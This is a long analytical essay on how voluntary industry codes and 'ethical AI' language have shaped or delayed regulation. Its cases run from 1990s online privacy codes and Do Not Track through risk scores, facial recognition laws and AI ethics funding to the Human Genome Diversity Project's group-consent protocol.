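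Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student and invited expert, told Tene and Hughes that advertising groups had filled the room to make it hard to agree on anything they disliked. Alexander Hanff, a privacy advocate, thought the industry gained from every missed deadline because companies could keep tracking people in the meantime. Tene and Hughes agree that the companies lost nothing by stalling, but they object to treating the industry as a single group. Some company representatives said they worried less about the advocates than about rivals who wanted a standard that would favour their own business.

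Those rivalries were a major reason the talks broke down. Advertisers had been willing to negotiate because they expected most people to leave the setting off. In August 2012, Microsoft decided to switch it on by default in Internet Explorer, the most widely used desktop browser, so a large share of internet users might now send the signal. Tene and Hughes's interviewees all described this as a disaster for the talks. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of the main advertising trade groups, withdrew in September 2013.

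The group finished the signal, and all the major browsers could send it by 2018, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). But few websites took on the duties meant to go with it. The final version of W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* records too little adoption to justify further work and no widespread sign that companies planned to comply. Jia (2019) announced the end of the work on the consortium's behalf on 17 January 2019.

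The talks produced no code that companies followed, but they may have given the advertisers extra time. In 2012 the FTC pointed to the group's "substantial progress", much as the regulator in Egorov and Harstad's model waits when a firm seems about to act. But the White House asked Congress for a consumer privacy law in February of that year, during the talks, and Congress did not pass one. The talks were therefore probably not the only obstacle to a law.

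### Did the codes keep a law away?

In 1999 the FTC praised the Online Privacy Alliance's guidelines and the new seal programmes, and a majority of its commissioners cited such codes when they concluded that a general privacy law was not yet appropriate. This is more direct evidence that self-regulation preempted a law than a match between dates would be, because the agency examined the codes when deciding whether to recommend legislation.

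The FTC's patience with self-regulation lasted less than a year. In 2000 a new survey found that too few websites followed the agency's basic principles of notice, choice, access and security, and the commissioners voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law. Two months later they praised the advertisers' new principles but still asked for legislation to back them up. Congress held hearings and one committee approved a bill, but it never became law. The codes were probably not the main reason, because they had failed to satisfy the agency that studied them most closely. Rubinstein points to strong opposition from parts of the industry and to rival committees that each claimed the subject. Companies may have stopped the law by lobbying, whether or not they had codes.

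Timothy Muris, who became the FTC's chairman in 2001, held back from supporting a general privacy law for reasons that did not depend on whether the codes worked. He doubted that anyone knew such a law's costs and benefits, and he pointed to severe problems with the privacy notices that financial institutions sent out under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Few of the codes were still operating after 2002, so they could not have done much to hold off a law from then on, yet Congress still did not pass one in the years that followed. At most, the codes probably delayed the FTC's recommendation of a law by two or three years. That delay could still have mattered, because the recommendation reached Congress only a year before the FTC changed course.

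The government's preference for self-regulation also helped produce the codes. The Clinton administration wanted private companies to take the lead in online commerce, and the Better Business Bureaus said they had created their programme partly to meet a need the administration had identified. Officials who are reluctant to legislate may ask for codes instead. Codes would then exist where there was no law, even if they had done nothing to prevent one.

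In 1998 the FTC still considered self-regulation the least intrusive and most efficient approach to online privacy, but it asked Congress for a law to protect children's privacy. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act that year, which requires websites to get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information from a child. The advertising industry had run its own watchdog for children's advertising since 1974, but this did not prevent the law. Voters and legislators probably cared more about protecting children than adults, which would have made the law harder to prevent with a voluntary programme.

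Gellman and Dixon, who write as privacy advocates, compare the programmes to a Potemkin village, put up quickly to look good from a distance. Their evidence on membership and missing audits is stronger than their evidence on motives, which rests largely on timing. They chose not to examine TRUSTe separately, although it survived the period and became a for-profit company in 2008. Its survival is only weak evidence in its favour, since they cite a 2006 analysis by Ben Edelman in which 5.4% of the sites TRUSTe certified were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites tested.

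### Codes with a law behind them

Rubinstein accepts many of these criticisms but concludes that governments should redesign voluntary codes rather than abandon them. He argues that companies know their own technology and that a general law may impose costs nobody has estimated. He also argues that writing a code can change the companies that take part. Their staff have to discuss how the industry ought to behave, and those who supported the code can then press their managers to follow it. The scholars Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees call the result an "industrial morality". The advertisers' group fits this argument poorly, since nearly all its members had left within three years.

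His more persuasive argument compares that group with two programmes in which the government had a larger role. Under the Safe Harbor agreement of 2000, American companies could receive personal data from Europe if they certified each year that they followed a set of privacy principles. About 2,000 did so, but studies found that many did not comply, and the FTC brought its first case only in 2009. The children's privacy law also has a safe harbour, which lets an industry body write its own guidelines. The FTC must approve them after public comment, and they must protect children at least as well as the law does. A company that follows them counts as complying with the law.

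The advertising industry's watchdog, the Children's Advertising Review Unit, won approval under this scheme in 2001. It reported almost 200 cases between 2000 and 2008, and Rubinstein writes that the companies agreed to change their practices in every case. One referral to the FTC ended in a $400,000 settlement. The unit also checked companies that had not joined. The FTC itself had brought only 15 cases under the law.

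Even so, fewer than 100 companies had joined any of the approved programmes. Rubinstein blames weak incentives, because members still had to do almost everything the law required and also bear the costs of membership. Gellman and Dixon suspect that self-regulation has little appeal once it can no longer prevent a law. Rubinstein proposes offering members greater benefits and letting regulators negotiate codes with industry and public interest groups, as environmental agencies have done with polluters. He notes that such negotiations often take place under a credible threat of stricter rules. Tene and Hughes similarly conclude about Do Not Track that such talks work best when formal rules will follow if they fail.

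### Federal privacy law in 2026

The United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, reported in September that experts saw almost no chance of one passing by the end of the year. Bills failed in 2022 and 2024, partly because lawmakers from California and other states did not want a national law to override their states' laws. Twenty-two states had privacy laws by June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Congress is now largely arguing about whether a federal law should preempt those state laws, and voluntary codes have little to do with that debate.

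The parties again find it easier to agree on rules for children. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) describes a House deal that June that included privacy provisions. The parties disagree over the general privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act. House Republicans introduced it in April to set one national standard, and Democrats object that it would remove stronger state protections.

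The bill would also give industry codes a formal place in the law. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that companies could submit codes to the Secretary of Commerce, who would invite public comment and consult the FTC before approving them. A company that took part in an approved code would count as complying with the parts of the law the code covered unless someone proved otherwise. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, independent organisations would enforce the codes, which would have to meet or exceed the Act's requirements. This looks like a broader version of the children's safe harbour, but such a code may protect people no better than the law it has to match. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told the House hearing that the bill would let businesses keep using data as they please if they disclose it in a privacy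 policy.

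## How ethical language changes the question being asked

The privacy codes of the late 1990s may have helped to hold off a law by making it look less necessary. Ethical language can also change what people want a law to do. Suppose a police force plans to buy facial recognition software, and residents ask whether the police should have it at all. The seller answers that it is working hard to make the software fair. If officials, researchers and reporters take up the subject of fairness, they will soon be arguing about how fair the software is and how to measure that. Meanwhile, the police may start using it, and a later law may require tests for bias instead of forbidding the purchase.

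Rodrigo Ochigame made this argument in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), an essay for The Intercept. Ochigame had worked for 14 months as a graduate student researcher on AI ethics under Joichi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, and stopped in August 2019, when Ito apologised for his ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Ochigame distinguishes three things a government can do about a controversial technology:

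- Pass no law, so that ethical principles and "responsible practices" remain voluntary.
- Pass a moderate law that encourages or requires technical adjustments and doesn't conflict much with profits.
- Pass a restrictive law that curbs the technology or bans its use.

Ochigame argues that technology companies tend to favour no law or a moderate one, and that talk of "ethical AI" supports this position. A company that describes the problem with its product as bias can offer to reduce the bias itself or accept a law that requires it to, and either way it keeps selling the product. Ochigame adds that some large companies may prefer a moderate law to none, because they can afford specialist compliance teams more easily than their smaller rivals.

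The events of 2018 fit this account. In May the public learned that Amazon was selling facial recognition to police departments, and in September it learned that IBM had secretly worked with the New York police on classifying people in surveillance footage by race. Campaigners wanted laws against such uses. In the same months Facebook announced Fairness Flow and IBM announced AI Fairness 360, tools that search for bias in data and models. Such bias is a real defect, but searching for it cannot settle whether the police should sort people on video by race.

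### Risk scores in California's courts

American courts often keep people in jail before trial unless they pay bail, so defendants may stay there because they are poor. In 2018, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 10 to end cash bail. The digital rights group EFF explains that every county would instead have to sort the people it arrested into low, medium or high risk of missing a court date or committing a crime that endangered the public. Counties would use risk assessment tools, which turn facts such as a person's criminal record into a score, based on patterns in data about other people. Legislators told the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to address "the identification and mitigation of any implicit bias" in these tools.

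Human Rights Watch (2018) reported that several of the bill's original co-sponsors came to oppose it. The organization itself objected to using such profiles to decide who could be jailed. Advocates who still supported the bill expected the court rules to reduce its problems. The Judicial Council of California (2018) published draft rules and invited comments until 14 December.

The Partnership on AI took an interest. Microsoft, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had founded it in 2016, and its members also included universities and non-profit groups, among them the Media Lab and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The Partnership described itself as "not a lobbying organization", but in November 2018 its staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement for the Judicial Council, and wrote that they saw "room to impact this legislation".

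Ochigame and three Media Lab colleagues objected the following month. Their research had led them to oppose risk assessment tools altogether, even with adjustments meant to make them fair. One colleague wrote to Ito that the draft seemed to "validate the use" of risk assessment by presenting the issue as a technical one that better data could solve. Another feared that an industry-led effort would make the tools look legitimate. A third complained that neither the ACLU nor MIT had any power in the Partnership, so their membership mainly lent it respectability.

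A hypothetical example shows why they thought better engineering would not address the problem. Courts in each of two districts release 1,000 people before trial, and 200 people in each district commit another offence. Police arrest 120 of the 200 in the first district, which they patrol heavily, and 60 in the second. A tool trained on arrests would put the average risk at 12% in the first district and 6% in the second, although people in both reoffend at the same rate. An auditor who compared these scores with later arrests would find that they matched exactly. Movva (2021), in *Fairness Deconstructed*, argues more generally that much research on fair algorithms fails to account for problems in the underlying crime data.

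The Partnership's statement focused on "minimum requirements for responsible deployment", such as checks on sampling bias, training for users and record-keeping. After the criticism, staff added a sentence to the final version reporting that many experts thought a court could never justly detain someone based on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing.

This "meek concession", as Ochigame calls it, was small. The Partnership attributed the view to "many experts" without adopting it. The view also rules out only detention based on a score without a hearing, so a judge could still hold a hearing and rely heavily on the score. The draft court rules encouraged this by directing courts to give the score "significant weight", a phrase that the research group Upturn and its allies criticized in *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*.

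Ochigame also notes that the concession came easily because none of the Partnership's major companies sold these tools. But if they had no product to protect, commercial interest is a weak explanation for the draft's technical approach. Perhaps the companies cared about the precedent, or perhaps a group of AI specialists responded to a court's request for comments by writing about what they knew.

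Ito's messages suggest that this was neither fully planned nor entirely accidental. He told the hedge fund manager David Siegel that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say" against risk scores. According to Ochigame, Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who was the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed in January 2019 how promoting AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Ito believed that Suleyman had wanted something more substantive and that the group was following "the trajectory that these things take". The Media Lab stayed in the Partnership. Most of this account comes from Ochigame, a participant who had volunteered with a prison abolition group and had a side in the dispute, but the quoted emails are hard to dismiss.

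The Partnership's later work was much bolder than its statement. In April 2019 it published the *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, which set out ten requirements and concluded that no existing tool would meet properly set standards on all of them. The Partnership distinguished accuracy (how well a tool predicts its own data) from validity (whether those data reflect the real world), which is the difference between the two districts above. It also described the cut-off between medium and high risk as a policy choice that toolmakers should not make alone. It advised legislators to compare the tools with other reforms, and listed no longer using them in detention decisions as one option.

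The other option was to improve the tools, and readers could treat the ten requirements as a list of repairs. Within a week or so, Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that had promoted pretrial risk assessment, endorsed the principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). It could hardly have endorsed The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, in which civil rights groups urged courts to end money bail and release most people before trial without using such tools. That July, 27 university researchers took a similar position. In *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*, Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle published the group's view that technical fixes could not solve the problems and that governments should pursue other reforms.

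The bail bond industry paid for a referendum that put S.B. 10 on hold, and voters settled the matter by rejecting the law in November 2020, so nobody can tell how the Partnership's statement would have affected the rules. The dispute is good evidence that an industry-backed group narrowed the question, but weaker evidence about avoiding regulation. A ban on risk scores would mostly have bound courts, and the companies behind the Partnership had almost nothing at stake.

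### Facial recognition: bans and bias tests

The companies had much more at stake in facial recognition, which all five of the Partnership's founders worked on. In 2019, San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned their own departments, including the police, from using it. Microsoft lobbied for laws that would allow its use but require technical measures such as tests for bias, most notably in its home state of Washington.

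Washington passed a law of this kind in March 2020. A state or local agency that wants to use facial recognition must first publish a report on its plans. The supplier must let outsiders test the software for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups, and must plan to correct any serious differences they find. A trained person must review decisions with major consequences, such as whether to refuse someone housing. Police generally need a warrant for continuous surveillance, except in emergencies.

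| | Risk scores before trial | Facial recognition by public agencies |
|---|---|---|
| No law | Courts choose their tools and suppliers follow their own principles | Agencies choose their software and suppliers follow their own principles |
| Moderate law | Courts may use scores but must address bias | Washington: agencies may use the software after reporting and testing |
| Restrictive law | Courts release most people without using scores | Four cities: departments may not use the software |

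Testing for bias helps people the software might mistake for suspects, but it doesn't help a person who doesn't want the police to know which protests she attends. A more accurate system is worse for her. The city bans apply regardless of the error rate. Under Washington's law, she depends on the warrant requirement, which limits how the police may use the technology and so goes beyond the technical adjustments Ochigame describes in moderate laws.

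Washington's approach has a reasonable defence. The law covers every public agency in a state of more than seven million people, while each ban covered one city. A moderate law may protect more people than a strict one that fails to pass. The state law also left room for stricter local rules, and in 2021 King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own departments from using facial recognition.

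Evidence of bias can be a reason to stop using a technology as well as a reason to repair it. Joy Buolamwini showed at the Media Lab that commercial face analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and in 2019 she asked Congress for a moratorium on police use. A company will naturally prefer to talk about repair, since it can make the repair itself.

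In June 2020 IBM said it would stop offering general facial recognition software, and Amazon and Microsoft made similar announcements. In her article for the collection *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), Bietti attributes these decisions to political pressure after the death of George Floyd rather than to the companies' ethics processes. IBM and Microsoft had published AI principles two years earlier, but they reconsidered whether to sell the product only after mass protests.

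### The wording of principles and posts

In a 2019 study, Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark examined the vision statements that organisations had issued for ethical AI. They criticised the statements for focusing on technical changes while neglecting structural injustice, and for presenting some people's concerns as universal. They also traced the statements to an older tradition of business ethics. Steinhoff's *AI ethics as subordinated innovation network* (2023) draws on their argument and describes that tradition's central premise as the belief that business and morality can be reconciled and everyone will win. Someone who starts from this premise has little reason to ask whether a company should abandon a profitable product.

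Steinhoff also cites the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, who analyzed guidelines and found that they concentrated on accountability, privacy and fairness. Engineers have developed, or can develop, technical fixes for these. Hardly any of the guidelines discussed AI in connection with care, welfare or social responsibility. There are exceptions, such as Google's 2018 principles, which ruled out weapons.

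In some cases, the narrowing is visible in the choice of words. Bietti recounts that the European Commission's AI expert group had spent months considering "red lines", or uses of AI that it would rule out, when company representatives insisted that the phrase not appear anywhere in the document and that "non-negotiable" be removed too. In the United States, the Pentagon's innovation board, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed AI ethics principles in November 2019 that avoided the word "fairness" because the armed forces do not want fights to be fair. Ochigame objects that the Pentagon's version of AI ethics leaves no room to consider prohibiting drones for targeted killing.

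Even where a principle survives, it may decide little. People on both sides of the S.B. 10 dispute could endorse fairness and still disagree about what a court should do. One might take fairness to mean that a score of 40% is equally reliable for Black and white defendants, and another that the tool wrongly labels equal shares of both groups as dangerous. The Partnership on AI explains that when the data show higher arrest rates for one group, a statistically accurate tool must produce more false alarms for that group, so no tool can fully satisfy both definitions. A third person might think it unfair to jail anybody because of what similar people have done.

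The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt compared AI with medicine in 2019, because AI guidelines closely resemble medicine's ethical principles. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have a long professional tradition of interpreting their principles, and can lose their licences. AI developers lack a comparable common aim, and their profession has few tested ways to turn principles into practice or to punish those who ignore them. Mittelstadt warned against celebrating agreement on principles when it hides deep political disagreement. Green finds the level of agreement among AI guidelines "almost eerie", given that bitter disputes over technology had prompted them.

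A technical version of ethics can prevail even if companies don't push for it. Widder (2024) interviewed 75 people who worked on technology, including researchers, developers and activists, for *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*. He found that ethics work gained some legitimacy when it relied on automation and numbers, while work based on people's lived experience did not. An engineer who brings a fairness score to a meeting may be taken more seriously than a colleague who describes what a tool does to a neighbourhood.

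The leading AI companies now talk less about ethics than about safety. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, measured this in OpenAI's public writing from December 2015 to July 2025, using 424 articles from the company's website and 30 research publications. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted together, and tallied each concept by year. They also used software to cluster phrases with similar meanings, and read the items that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word.

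| Mentions in website articles | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Safety | 16 | 121 | 64 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 40 | 18 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 122 | 57 |

Only 16 of the 424 website articles (3.8%) contained any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it only once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer and gave his previous job title at Uber. OpenAI had labelled 52 research posts "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 mentioned ethics in the text. The word was more common in the company's research publications, appearing in 31 of the 180 reviewed.

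Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's language of safety and risk leaves out the frameworks that academics and campaigners use to discuss ethics. The word counts support a modest version of this claim. They are raw totals, so some of the rise in "safety" reflects longer or more numerous posts, though the extra text makes the near absence of "ethics" more noticeable. The 143 mentions of "policy" in 2017 probably have little to do with government, because in reinforcement learning a policy is the rule by which a program chooses its actions. OpenAI could also discuss discrimination or job losses at length without using the word "ethics".

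The findings do not fit well with the charge of ethics washing, since a company that hardly mentions ethics is not using the word to protect itself. Talk of safety might protect a company in the same way, but it narrows the question differently. A developer that asks whether a model is safe enough to release at least admits that the answer could be no. But that question does not cover who should control such models or whose jobs they should replace, and passing every safety test would not settle either issue.

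### Who pays for the research

Ochigame holds that companies also shaped the debate by funding it. From 2017, Ito financed many projects through the $27 million Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, which the Media Lab ran with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Most of the money came from two technology investors, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board. The Knight Foundation was another major supporter. The fund's first director had led Google's public policy work on AI. Omidyar also funded The Intercept, which published Ochigame's criticism.

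Companies also gave money directly. In 2019 Facebook gave $7.5 million for an AI ethics centre in Munich, and Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million research programme on fairness with the US National Science Foundation. Google, Facebook and Microsoft sponsored the field's main conference on fairness and accountability, which the MIT–Harvard fund also supported. In April 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger told Times Higher Education that companies were paying for ethics research to create the illusion of action and stall real regulation.

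A sponsor can influence research without dictating its results. Cynthia Dwork was lead author of a 2012 paper by Microsoft scientists that helped found the study of algorithmic fairness. She told Ochigame that discriminatory advertising had long concerned her, and that managers encouraged the work because Microsoft was building a new advertising system and wanted it "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame considers her motives honest. Her managers' motive was not obviously sinister either, since a company should want its adverts to comply with discrimination law. But managers who wanted to target adverts fairly had no reason to fund a colleague who doubted they should target adverts at all.

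The fund's record counts against a crude version of the charge. It paid for *Interventions over Predictions* (2017), in which Chelsea Barabas, Ito and others argued that the central ethical question about risk scores was their purpose, not simply their bias or accuracy. Two directors of the Berkman Klein Center signed the 27 researchers' 2019 statement. The AI Now Institute, which Ochigame lists among the organisations with Microsoft and Google money, joined Upturn in criticizing California's draft rules. Sponsors evidently did not prevent any of this, but all of it concerned a product that the sponsoring companies did not sell.

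In Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues' *Economies of Virtue* (2022), Corinne Cath and Os Keyes draw on their experience as doctoral researchers in a field that depends on industry funding. They argue that companies mostly leave the content of research alone but influence which criticisms seem acceptable and which colleagues a researcher can work with. Steinhoff goes further, describing AI ethics as a network of outside researchers whose work the largest companies indirectly plan and then use in their business. He acknowledges that his argument is theoretical and needs empirical study. Researchers could test it by comparing how often industry-funded and independently funded papers recommend restricting technologies that the industry funders sell.

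### Whether ethics itself is to blame

Some researchers objected that Ochigame's account erased independent work, an understandable objection given the word "invention" in the title. Phan and colleagues, who reprinted the essay with admiration, describe a field that was already active before the corporate principles appeared. In 2012 Safiya Noble wrote about how search engines represented women, and in 2013 Latanya Sweeney published evidence of racial discrimination in online adverts. American civil rights groups issued principles for the use of large datasets in February 2014. Phan and colleagues also say that industry money enabled a great deal of good independent scholarship.

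Ochigame mentions that a handful of papers predated the boom and calls some of the later research useful and nuanced. The essay also makes the much stronger claim that most well-funded work on ethical AI favours adjusting technologies over restricting them, but gives no count to support it. The objection weakens the claim that companies created the field more than the claim that they influenced it, because even if outsiders raised the first questions about discrimination, companies may have paid mainly for research on those with technical answers.

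Bietti agrees that companies misuse ethical language, but her objection is philosophical: she thinks many critics have accepted the companies' thin idea of what ethics is. She finds that these critics treat law and ethics as separate, confuse moral inquiry with the self-interested politics of the companies that advertise it, and contrast ethics with social justice as if justice were not a moral idea. She attributes the first mistake mainly to Nemitz, who asked which problems society could leave to ethics and which needed law. Following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, she replies that people cannot write, interpret or apply law without making moral commitments, so rejecting ethics also means rejecting the reasons for having one law instead of another.

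Nemitz could accept all of this and keep his main point, that a court can enforce a statute against an unwilling company but not the company's own code, even if both rest on the same moral idea. Bietti would not disagree. She thinks self-regulation is sometimes welcome, such as when a public agency is unlikely to be effective, but she argues that morality itself requires effective laws and outside checks on AI systems, especially those that affect vulnerable people.

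She makes three arguments of her own against corporate ethics. Work that a company pays for and controls seldom does society much good, because it mainly serves the company. It also loses much of its value as inquiry, because the people doing it cannot follow an argument beyond the limits their employer sets. Even good work can mislead the public if the company presents it as a complete solution. Her example is Facebook's Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that rules on disputed posts. She argues that the board draws attention to decisions about content while Facebook goes on designing the algorithms that determine what people see.

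The second part bears most directly on Ochigame's argument. Bietti considers an ethicist who reviews a facial recognition system that identifies white people more accurately than Black people. The ethicist is right to want the error corrected, but a serious moral inquiry would also include whether the police, or anyone, should use the system. On this view, ethics covers whether to use a technology at all, and it narrows when an employer or sponsor stops the inquiry early. The remedy would be to leave ethicists free to finish their arguments, though a company has little reason to do so when the conclusion might require it to give up a product.

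Green sees a similar pattern in how scientists, including geneticists, have taken up ethics, and he reaches a compatible conclusion through a different argument. He thinks it is fruitless to argue for or against ethics, because nobody favours being unethical, and that the real dispute is over what "ethics" means in practice and who has the authority to define it. He therefore distinguishes ethics as a discipline from the codes, teams and courses called "ethics", and proposes judging these by who defines them and what effects they have. For S.B. 10, that would mean asking who drafted the Partnership's list of requirements, which members could change it, and whether it would have kept anyone out of jail.

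Salomé Viljoen argues in the collection Green edited that the same questions apply to law. People fight over the content of laws too, and existing laws helped create the problems that tech ethics is supposed to solve. Washington's facial recognition law is binding, and a company that sells the technology lobbied for the law's approach.

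## The parallel in population genetics

Green supports his account of tech ethics with two episodes from genetics. In 1975, biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on principles for genetic engineering. In the 1990s, population geneticists, who study how common gene variants are in different groups of people, tried to collect DNA from around the world. When Indigenous organisations objected, the project's North American committee wrote a demanding ethics protocol. Green argues that in both cases ethics helped scientists avoid political questions about their work. The population geneticists had no product to sell, so their project also helps show how far the pattern depends on profit.

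### The Human Genome Diversity Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 to read a complete set of human DNA. In October 1991, five researchers, including Luca Cavalli-Sforza of Stanford and Allan Wilson and Mary-Claire King of Berkeley, proposed a companion project in the journal *Genomics*. It would survey how DNA varies among the world's peoples, mainly to learn about human evolution and ancient migrations. In *Reflections on the Human Genome Diversity Project*, Ramachandran and Rosenberg (2026) interviewed King and two other leaders of the project, the geneticist Marcus Feldman and the law professor Henry Greely.

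The founders disagreed about whom to sample. Wilson wanted one person, or a very few, from as many regions of the world as possible. Cavalli-Sforza wanted to compare populations, which he thought of largely as groups that shared a language. Wilson died in July 1991, and his plan faded. Participants in a workshop at Stanford a year later started from an estimate of 5,000 populations, which Feldman says came from the number of languages in a reference book. They proposed sampling 25 people from each of 400 populations, for a total of 10,000 donors.

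The report of a second workshop, in October 1992, gave special attention to small groups that seemed likely to disappear, and called them "isolates of historic interest". The Third World Network, a Malaysia-based advocacy organisation, replied that these were fully human communities with rights of their own. *“Bioethics in Action” and Human Population Genetics Research* (Brodwin, 2005) cites a count of more than 30 advocacy groups that eventually issued declarations against the project.

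Some of them feared patents. The US government had tried to patent a cell line (a stock of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory) from a Guaymi woman in Panama, until the Guaymi people's congress challenged the claim. Others objected that the people whose blood the scientists wanted had no part in planning the research. A Maori leader wrote that the issue was not DNA but colonisation, and complained that the project's documents never mentioned the land and languages Indigenous peoples had already lost. In 1994, *End of the Rainbow*, an article in the magazine Discover, asked whether the project was "scientific colonialism".

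Greely answered many of the critics himself, telling them that the project would not support gene patents and would include peoples whom other genetic research ignored. In December 1993 he flew alone to Guatemala to address the World Council of Indigenous Peoples, where he was accused of working for the CIA. The council condemned what opponents were calling the "vampire project".

The following year the MacArthur Foundation gave Stanford $170,000 for the project's ethics committee and for "the development of a communications plan". The joint grant suggests that somebody saw the objections partly as a public relations problem. King recalls that the foundation wanted to help the organisers "resolve the difficulties we were having with RAFI and RAFI-like operations". RAFI, the Rural Advancement Foundation International, was an activist group that opposed all patents on living things and had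 led the early criticism.

| Source and purpose | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation: planning workshops | 1992 | $178,178 |
| MacArthur Foundation: ethics committee and communications plan | 1994 | $170,000 |
| National Science Foundation: pilot study of legal and ethical issues | 1997 | $36,000 |
| National Science Foundation: pilot study of cross-cultural issues with Plains Apaches | 1997 | $110,000 |
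| National Science Foundation: six technical pilot studies | 1997 | $563,523 |

The grants that Ramachandran and Rosenberg could trace total only about $1.06 million. The organisers had hoped for at least $25 million, a little under 1% of what the Human Genome Project eventually cost. Ethics, communications and work with a Native community account for $316,000 of the traced grants, or 30%, whereas the Human Genome Project set aside up to 3% of its budget for ethics.

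A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the project in 1997. Its report was so balanced that Science announced that the council had approved the project, while Nature's headline said it "does not merit federal funding". The organisers considered the report conditionally favourable. No large grant followed, and the coordinated project had stopped by the end of the decade. Dozens of researchers instead contributed cells at their own laboratories' expense, and a research centre in Paris agreed to store them. In April 2002 the contributors announced that DNA from 1,064 cell lines was available to other scientists, who have used it heavily since.

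### What group consent required

Greely chaired the committee that wrote the project's model ethical protocol, which a law review published in 1997. Medical researchers normally need the informed consent of each person they study. The protocol added group consent, which is permission from the community as well. Greely argued on ethical grounds that a study of the Old Order Amish, for example, is about the Amish and affects all of them, including those who gave no blood. If it found them prone to a disease, every member might be stigmatized. He also acknowledges the political argument that a project is much easier to defend if it promises not to sample groups that refuse.

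Under the procedure Brodwin describes, researchers who wanted to sample Navajo people would have needed the consent of each donor, of the donor's village, and of the Navajo tribe through its council. For Lubavitcher Jews, they would have needed the consent of each donor, the local community and the movement's religious leaders. They would have had to consult a higher authority if the people sampled saw themselves as part of a larger group and accepted somebody's authority within it. Navajo belongs to the Na-Dene language family, for example, but nobody governs all speakers of Na-Dene languages, so researchers would have had nobody to consult at that level. The sampled population would have decided which larger groups counted. According to the protocol, obtaining consent might take a year or more of contact, explanation and service to the community.

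This was far more than geneticists usually had to do. King points out that doctors may test a patient's genes without asking the patient's brothers and sisters, who share many of the same variants. Some of Greely's colleagues thought that group consent was too restrictive and that individuals should decide for themselves. The project's international committee never adopted group consent. Greely says that the North American committee did, although Brodwin wrote in 2005 that neither committee had officially adopted it. The difference had no practical effect, because the North American committee never collected any samples.

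Group consent also depends on how the group is defined. Under the protocol, the researchers choose a population without asking the people concerned whether they belong together, and that population then says who may speak for it. Suppose that geneticists want to study the speakers of a language who live in three villages. Two villages agree, but the third regards itself as a separate people and refuses. Nobody may then take blood in the third village, but the geneticists can still publish findings about "the speakers of the language". Readers will apply those findings to the third village too, although it had no chance to dispute the grouping.

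Reardon made a version of this criticism in 2001. As Brodwin summarises it, the power to name higher authorities meant little because scientists had already decided which people formed the group. In the subtitle of a 1998 article, the bioethicist Eric Juengst called groups as gatekeepers "Conceptually Confusing, Morally Hazardous, and Practically Useless". His objection was more philosophical. Population geneticists study demes, sets of people with a significant level of genetic similarity. A deme has no council and may not match any tribe or village. Juengst argued that asking a deme for permission makes no sense, and that the protocol hid this difficulty by substituting social groups for demes.

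If Juengst's criticism is right, researchers should probably go back to asking individuals. Reardon's criticism suggests instead that communities should have a say much earlier, when scientists decide which groups to compare.

The project's opponents did not agree on an answer either. RAFI's director, Pat Mooney, wanted Indigenous organisations to approve the research under United Nations supervision, but RAFI said it did not represent Indigenous people. The director of another group recommended a commission that Indigenous organisations had founded in 1991. Greely thought the council he met in Guatemala drew heavily on the Andean countries. Group consent was easiest to apply in North America, because the United States and Canada recognised governments for most of their Native peoples. Even there, the protocol had to allow for elders whom a community might respect more than its official government.

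### Ethics as an addition to science

Reardon (2004), in *Race to the Finish*, describes the organisers as some of biology's most respected and socially conscious scientists, and does not accuse them of cynicism. She asks how they came to look like racists or vampires to their critics. She argues that scientific practices already contain political decisions, including decisions about who may define race. An ethics committee that starts work after scientists have made those decisions will not examine them.

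The disagreement between Wilson and Cavalli-Sforza is a good example. The choice of sampling method affected how the survey would describe humanity, although the dispute looks technical and the scientists at the first workshop argued mostly about statistics and sample sizes. Cavalli-Sforza's survey of 400 populations would describe humanity as a collection of populations, while Wilson's survey of points on a map would not have to. Even Wilson's plan required people whose ancestors had long lived in each region, so somebody would have had to decide who belonged there.

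King remembers community consent as "real from the very beginning", which counts against the idea that ethics was an afterthought. Feldman recalls that the second workshop discussed how to obtain consent from peoples who had never been asked for it. But both memories are compatible with Reardon's argument, because the organisers discussed how to get permission from populations that they themselves would choose.

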